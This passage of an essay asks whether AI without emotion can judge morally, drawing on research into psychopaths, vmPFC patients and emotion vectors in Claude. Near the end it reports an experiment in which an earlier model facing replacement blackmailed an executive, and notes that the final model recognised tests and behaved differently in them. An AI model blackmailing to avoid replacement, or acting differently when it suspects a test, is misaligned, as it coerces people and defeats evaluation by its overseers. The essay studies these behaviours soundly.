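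Emotional language can change verdicts too. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding an emotion such as pride or fear to a situation reversed up to 20 percent of verdicts, though more capable models were less susceptible. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, reports a double dissociation inside three models between questions about rules and questions about consequences, but interprets it as sensitivity to styles of moral reasoning, not as evidence that the models have adopted moral principles.

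Researchers can compare a vmPFC patient's moral verdicts with a known injury and loss of emotion. A language model's verdicts are harder to explain, because developers train models on how to respond to moral questions, and often to avoid harmful answers. When GPT-4o refuses to push the man off the footbridge, the answer alone does not show whether the refusal comes from the human writing it learned from, from this later training, or from a safety filter outside the model.

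## Whether an AI without feeling judges competently or like an impaired person

A language model that condemns an assault can seem like the witness who saw a stranger being kicked and felt nothing. Several writers compare such an AI to a psychopath, who supposedly knows the moral rules without feeling their force. The comparison relies on claims about psychopaths that later research has weakened, and it leaves out where a model's moral judgments come from.

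### The comparison with psychopaths

Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, tries to make this popular comparison precise. She describes both psychopaths and AI agents as amoral yet rational, because they lack emotions such as guilt and compassion but can work out how to reach their goals. She has in mind AI that pursues an assigned goal as effectively as it can. If the goal is to win at chess, for instance, such a system might blackmail its opponent. She doesn't take the likeness literally, since psychopaths are conscious and can suffer, and she sees too little evidence that AI is or can. Applied to moral judgment, the argument runs roughly as follows:

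1. AI has no moral emotions.
2. Psychopaths have no moral emotions either.
3. This lack leaves psychopaths unable to make genuine moral judgments.
4. So AI cannot make genuine moral judgments, however well it reasons about means and ends.

The claim that psychopaths have no moral emotions is too strong, since the evidence suggests at most a partial loss of concern for others.

In Blair's 1995 experiment, psychopaths tended to treat conventional rules like moral ones. Nerantzi cites the experiment to show that psychopaths cannot judge, but she describes the opposite mistake, writing that they treat every offence as merely conventional. Most later studies did not find that psychopaths fail to distinguish the two kinds of rule. Blair also tested patients in secure hospitals, whereas Nerantzi compares AI to callous people who lead orderly, successful lives. The meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues,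 which mostly covered people outside prison, found only a weak link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

Her description of AI as rational but unemotional also fits badly with another of her examples, Damasio's patient Elliot. Elliot, usually identified as the patient EVR, was emotionally numb after his operation and could hardly choose a time for a doctor's appointment. If losing emotion impairs practical reasoning this much, an agent with no emotion should be severely indecisive, but language models are not.

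### Pain and vulnerability

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that AI cannot be moral, without relying on evidence about psychopaths. She imagines creatures that behave exactly like people, giving to charity or betraying their friends, but feel nothing. They could not be moral agents, she argues, because nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. The "values" of an AI that has never felt anything would be at most a list of items with numerical weights.

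Véliz's conclusion is about agency, which includes being answerable for one's actions. A machine that isn't answerable might still reach sound verdicts, but Véliz expects it not to, because it would follow a substitute for morality. For example, if a programmer told it never to make people cry, it would object to vaccinating children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would then go wrong in the next unforeseen case.

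The autistic children in the "cry baby" experiment avoided this mistake. They did not condemn Tammy just because James cried. These children could feel pain, so the result doesn't refute Véliz, but giving a model the same story with new details would show whether it judges an act wrong just because someone cries.

People born unable to feel physical pain are a closer test of Véliz's claim. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that 12 such people recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did, but underestimated it in films of injuries when they could not see or hear the victim react. Their learned knowledge of pain was therefore enough in some situations but not others. They still had other unpleasant feelings, and Véliz could say these gave them the basic understanding she requires.

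The example of psychopaths supports her view less than she suggests. She cites them as intelligent people who cannot appreciate morality, but concedes that they can feel pain. The example therefore cannot show that feeling pain is necessary for moral agency, though it might show that feeling pain is not enough.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies to Véliz that a being with no experience could know a great deal about pain, including that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do. People can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what suffering is like for it. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She argues only that an unconscious moral agent is possible, not that today's AI is one.

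Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a team that includes Damasio, argue that AI which only recognises or acts out emotions will tend towards sociopathic behaviour, and that it needs to be vulnerable itself. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, explains how Damasio would make AI vulnerable. Designers would make it treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it.

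Psychopaths have something to lose too, though, and Crable notes that they fear the consequences for themselves, so vulnerability evidently doesn't guarantee concern for others. Damasio's design would work only if harm to other people reliably upset the AI's balance, and the AI would first have to recognise the harm. The design might give an AI a motive to act on its moral verdicts, but it would not explain how the AI reached them.

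### Normal verdicts with little emotion

Patients with vmPFC damage, psychopaths and people with alexithymia all make the same moral judgments as other people in most cases. If large losses of feeling change moral judgments so little, perhaps those judgments don't need much feeling, and an AI with none could judge competently.

But these people all have some emotion, so their ability to judge competently doesn't show that an AI with none could do the same. Most of the vmPFC patients also grew up with normal emotions. Those injured in infancy or childhood are more like an AI that has never felt anything, and they were more willing to approve of harming others for their own benefit.

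### Verdicts learned from people who feel

Both arguments leave out how a language model learns its moral judgments. Many people have imagined pushing the man off the footbridge, recoiled, and written that it would be wrong. A model that learns to predict their writing learns to give the same answer, so its answer depends partly on the horror those writers felt. Similarly, a colour-blind painter can paint a convincing red tomato if a friend with normal colour vision has labelled his tubes of paint.

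Psychopaths learn from other people's verdicts too, which is why Levy suspects that they only repeat them. But psychopaths also have their own desires, resentments and experience of being hurt. A model's verdicts come almost entirely from human writing and its developer's further training, so Levy's suspicion applies more strongly to models. For the same reason, a model's normal verdicts are poor evidence that moral judgment doesn't need emotion.

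Some of emotion's effects on moral judgment seem to pass from people to models. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* tested seven models and found that adding a positive emotion to a situation raised their ratings of how acceptable it was, while adding a negative one lowered them. A model could have learned this pattern from the way people write about right and wrong.

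*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) identified internal patterns corresponding to five kinds of moral concern in 14 models. Strengthening a pattern shifted the model's answers to a questionnaire about moral values roughly in proportion. This also worked in models that had only been trained to predict text, so the moral concepts that affect a model's answers do not come solely from later training in how to behave.

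Other effects of emotion may not carry over as well. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, gave four models three types of choice in April 2025. A choice between workers' safety and higher profits sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, and people find it easy. They find it harder to choose between two ordinary goods, such as better pay and a shorter commute. Hardest of all is a choice between two sacred values, such as workers' safety and protecting the environment. The models rated the difficulty of each choice, and higher numbers mean harder:

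| Model | Sacred against ordinary | Two ordinary values | Two sacred values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.06 | 5.61 | 4.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 5.20 |
| GPT-4o | 2.62 | 4.88 | 5.37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 3.60 |

Every model chose the sacred value over the ordinary one every time, as most people would. But three of the four did not rank the choice between two sacred values as the hardest, and the models were more decisive about it than people are. The models might be reaching normal verdicts without the distress that usually goes with them. However, GPT-4o ranked the choices by difficulty in the same order as people in 13 of its 15 trials, and Claude did so in only one. Unless GPT-4o feels something that Claude does not, the difference probably comes from their training.

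Training a model on text with the emotional language removed would not be enough to show how much human emotion has shaped models, because even a bare statement that pushing the man is wrong may be the result of someone's horror.

### What "affectless" means

Calling an AI affectless can mean that it feels nothing, or that no process inside it functions as an emotion does. An AI could be affectless in one sense but not the other. A smoke alarm reacts to smoke and warns people to leave a building, which is part of what fear of fire does, but nobody thinks the alarm feels afraid.

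In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that function like emotions. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity on each story. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all of them to get a characteristic pattern, or vector, for that emotion.

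The vectors became active in situations that would make a person feel the matching emotion. When someone asked for ways to keep young, low-income players spending on a game of chance, the anger vector was active while the model reasoned about how this would exploit the players. It was less active after the model had refused. The anger vector also became active when the model refused other harmful requests.

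To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and scored each activity with the Elo system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

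In another test, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less common.

These experiments are good evidence that the model has states that function in some ways like emotions. They measured preferences and behavior rather than moral judgments, so they do not show that the anger vector makes the model condemn anything. Researchers could test this by suppressing the vector and checking whether the model still condemns exploiting the players.

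The states also differ from human emotions. They seem to represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the model's own character, the user or someone in a story. A person who is angry with a swindler usually stays angry for longer and has a pounding heart. Sofroniew and colleagues call the model's states functional emotions and say their work does not address whether the model feels anything.

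The researchers think the emotion vectors come largely from human writing, since the same patterns appeared before the model was trained as an assistant. Claude may therefore have inherited ways of representing emotion as well as the moral judgments that emotion helped people reach. Training as an assistant made gloomy and reflective states more active and exuberant ones less active. It also made the model less willing to choose unsafe tasks.

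### Different answers under the three claims

Under the constitutive claim, an AI that has never had feelings, or any disposition to have them, makes no moral judgments, so it is neither competent nor impaired at making them. Its answers could still be useful as reports of what people think. Prinz would probably not accept functional emotions as a substitute, because he thinks emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. Gibbard's weaker view is more favourable to AI, since something that felt neither guilt nor resentment might still be able to judge when those feelings would be rational.

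The causal claim is about how people normally reach moral verdicts, so it allows that an AI without feeling could reach the same verdicts in another way, just as aeroplanes take off without flapping their wings. Researchers would have to test the AI's verdicts to find out whether it judges competently. Even if it did, people might still need emotion to do the same.

If the developmental claim, that learning moral judgment requires feeling, covers every possible learner, an unfeeling AI that judged competently would refute it. If the claim covers only human children, the AI would show that there is another way to learn, from the written judgments of people who once learned through feeling. Its competence would then depend on those judgments, and it might judge badly in situations nobody has written about. An AI also need not share the problems of people with early vmPFC damage, who may have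 judged badly because they could not learn from punishment, since developers train models largely by correcting them.

### Tests of competence

An AI's normal answers to familiar moral questions are weak evidence that it judges competently. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that predicts people's moral verdicts to a program that predicts people's answers to arithmetic problems and so repeats their mistakes. On 12 published moral stories, 590 human assessors judged that the six models tested reasoned at least as well as people without training in philosophy. But when the researchers wrote new stories and hid the morally important facts among irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them.

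Better tests would use rules and events that a model could not have read about. Suppose a polar research station has one rule against whistling in the sample room and another against draining the battery of a colleague's heated jacket.

**Permission.** The station's commander announces that anyone may now whistle or drain the battery. A competent judge should say that whistling is now fine, but that draining the battery would still be wrong because the colleague could freeze. Semler thinks that having moral concepts requires drawing at least this distinction. A model that drew it would have applied it to new rules, though it might still feel nothing. A model that continued to forbid both acts would be answering like Blair's psychopaths, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be cautious. A model that allowed both would be treating morality as a matter of authority, which is the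 mistake Blair had expected psychopaths to make.

Stories about accidents and failed attempts can test how a model weighs intentions. Suppose one researcher drains the battery of a heated jacket that she reasonably believes is her own spare, and its owner gets frostbite. Another drains a rival's jacket to hurt him, but the rival stays indoors. Most people would blame the second researcher more, and a model that did the same in many such stories would be giving proper weight to intentions. A model that excused the failed attempt would resemble vmPFC patients in its verdicts, while one that harshly condemned the accident would resemble some autistic adults. Neither pattern would prove that the model lacked an emotion, because it might have misunderstood what the researchers believed. The test should also include questions about those beliefs.

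The model reads a week of station records full of menus and weather reports, with one line about a man who came back with white, numb fingers after someone drained his jacket. It must then judge whether anyone did wrong and explain why. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence, only 33 of which asked for reasons.

Mentioning the man's fingers would show that the model had detected the harm. But models are trained on many explanations that mention victims, so the researchers should also change the records to say that the jacket was empty and nobody needed it. If the verdict became much milder, the harm to the man probably affected it. If the verdict stayed the same, the model's stated reason may have had little effect on it. A model that cited only the rule would resemble both Blair's psychopaths and the autistic adults in France, who otherwise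 judged normally, so citing only the rule would not by itself be a sign of impairment.

To test whether the model acts on its moral judgments, the researchers first ask it whether it would be wrong to drain power from a colleague's jacket to keep a freezer running. Later, in what appears to be a separate task, the model controls the station's power, and the freezer is about to fail. If it answered that draining the jacket would be wrong and now leaves the jackets alone, its action matches its answer, but it may only be following the station's rule. The researchers could check this by repeating the task without the rule.

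If an AI does something it has called wrong, its judgment may be sound and its motivation weak. Marshall and colleagues think of psychopaths this way. A motivational internalist would instead doubt that the AI had sincerely judged the act wrong. Snoswell and colleagues think models already understand morality much better than they act on it. Good conduct is harder to interpret if the model realises it is being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Claude for their blackmail experiment because the final version recognised such tests so often that it never committed blackmail in them.
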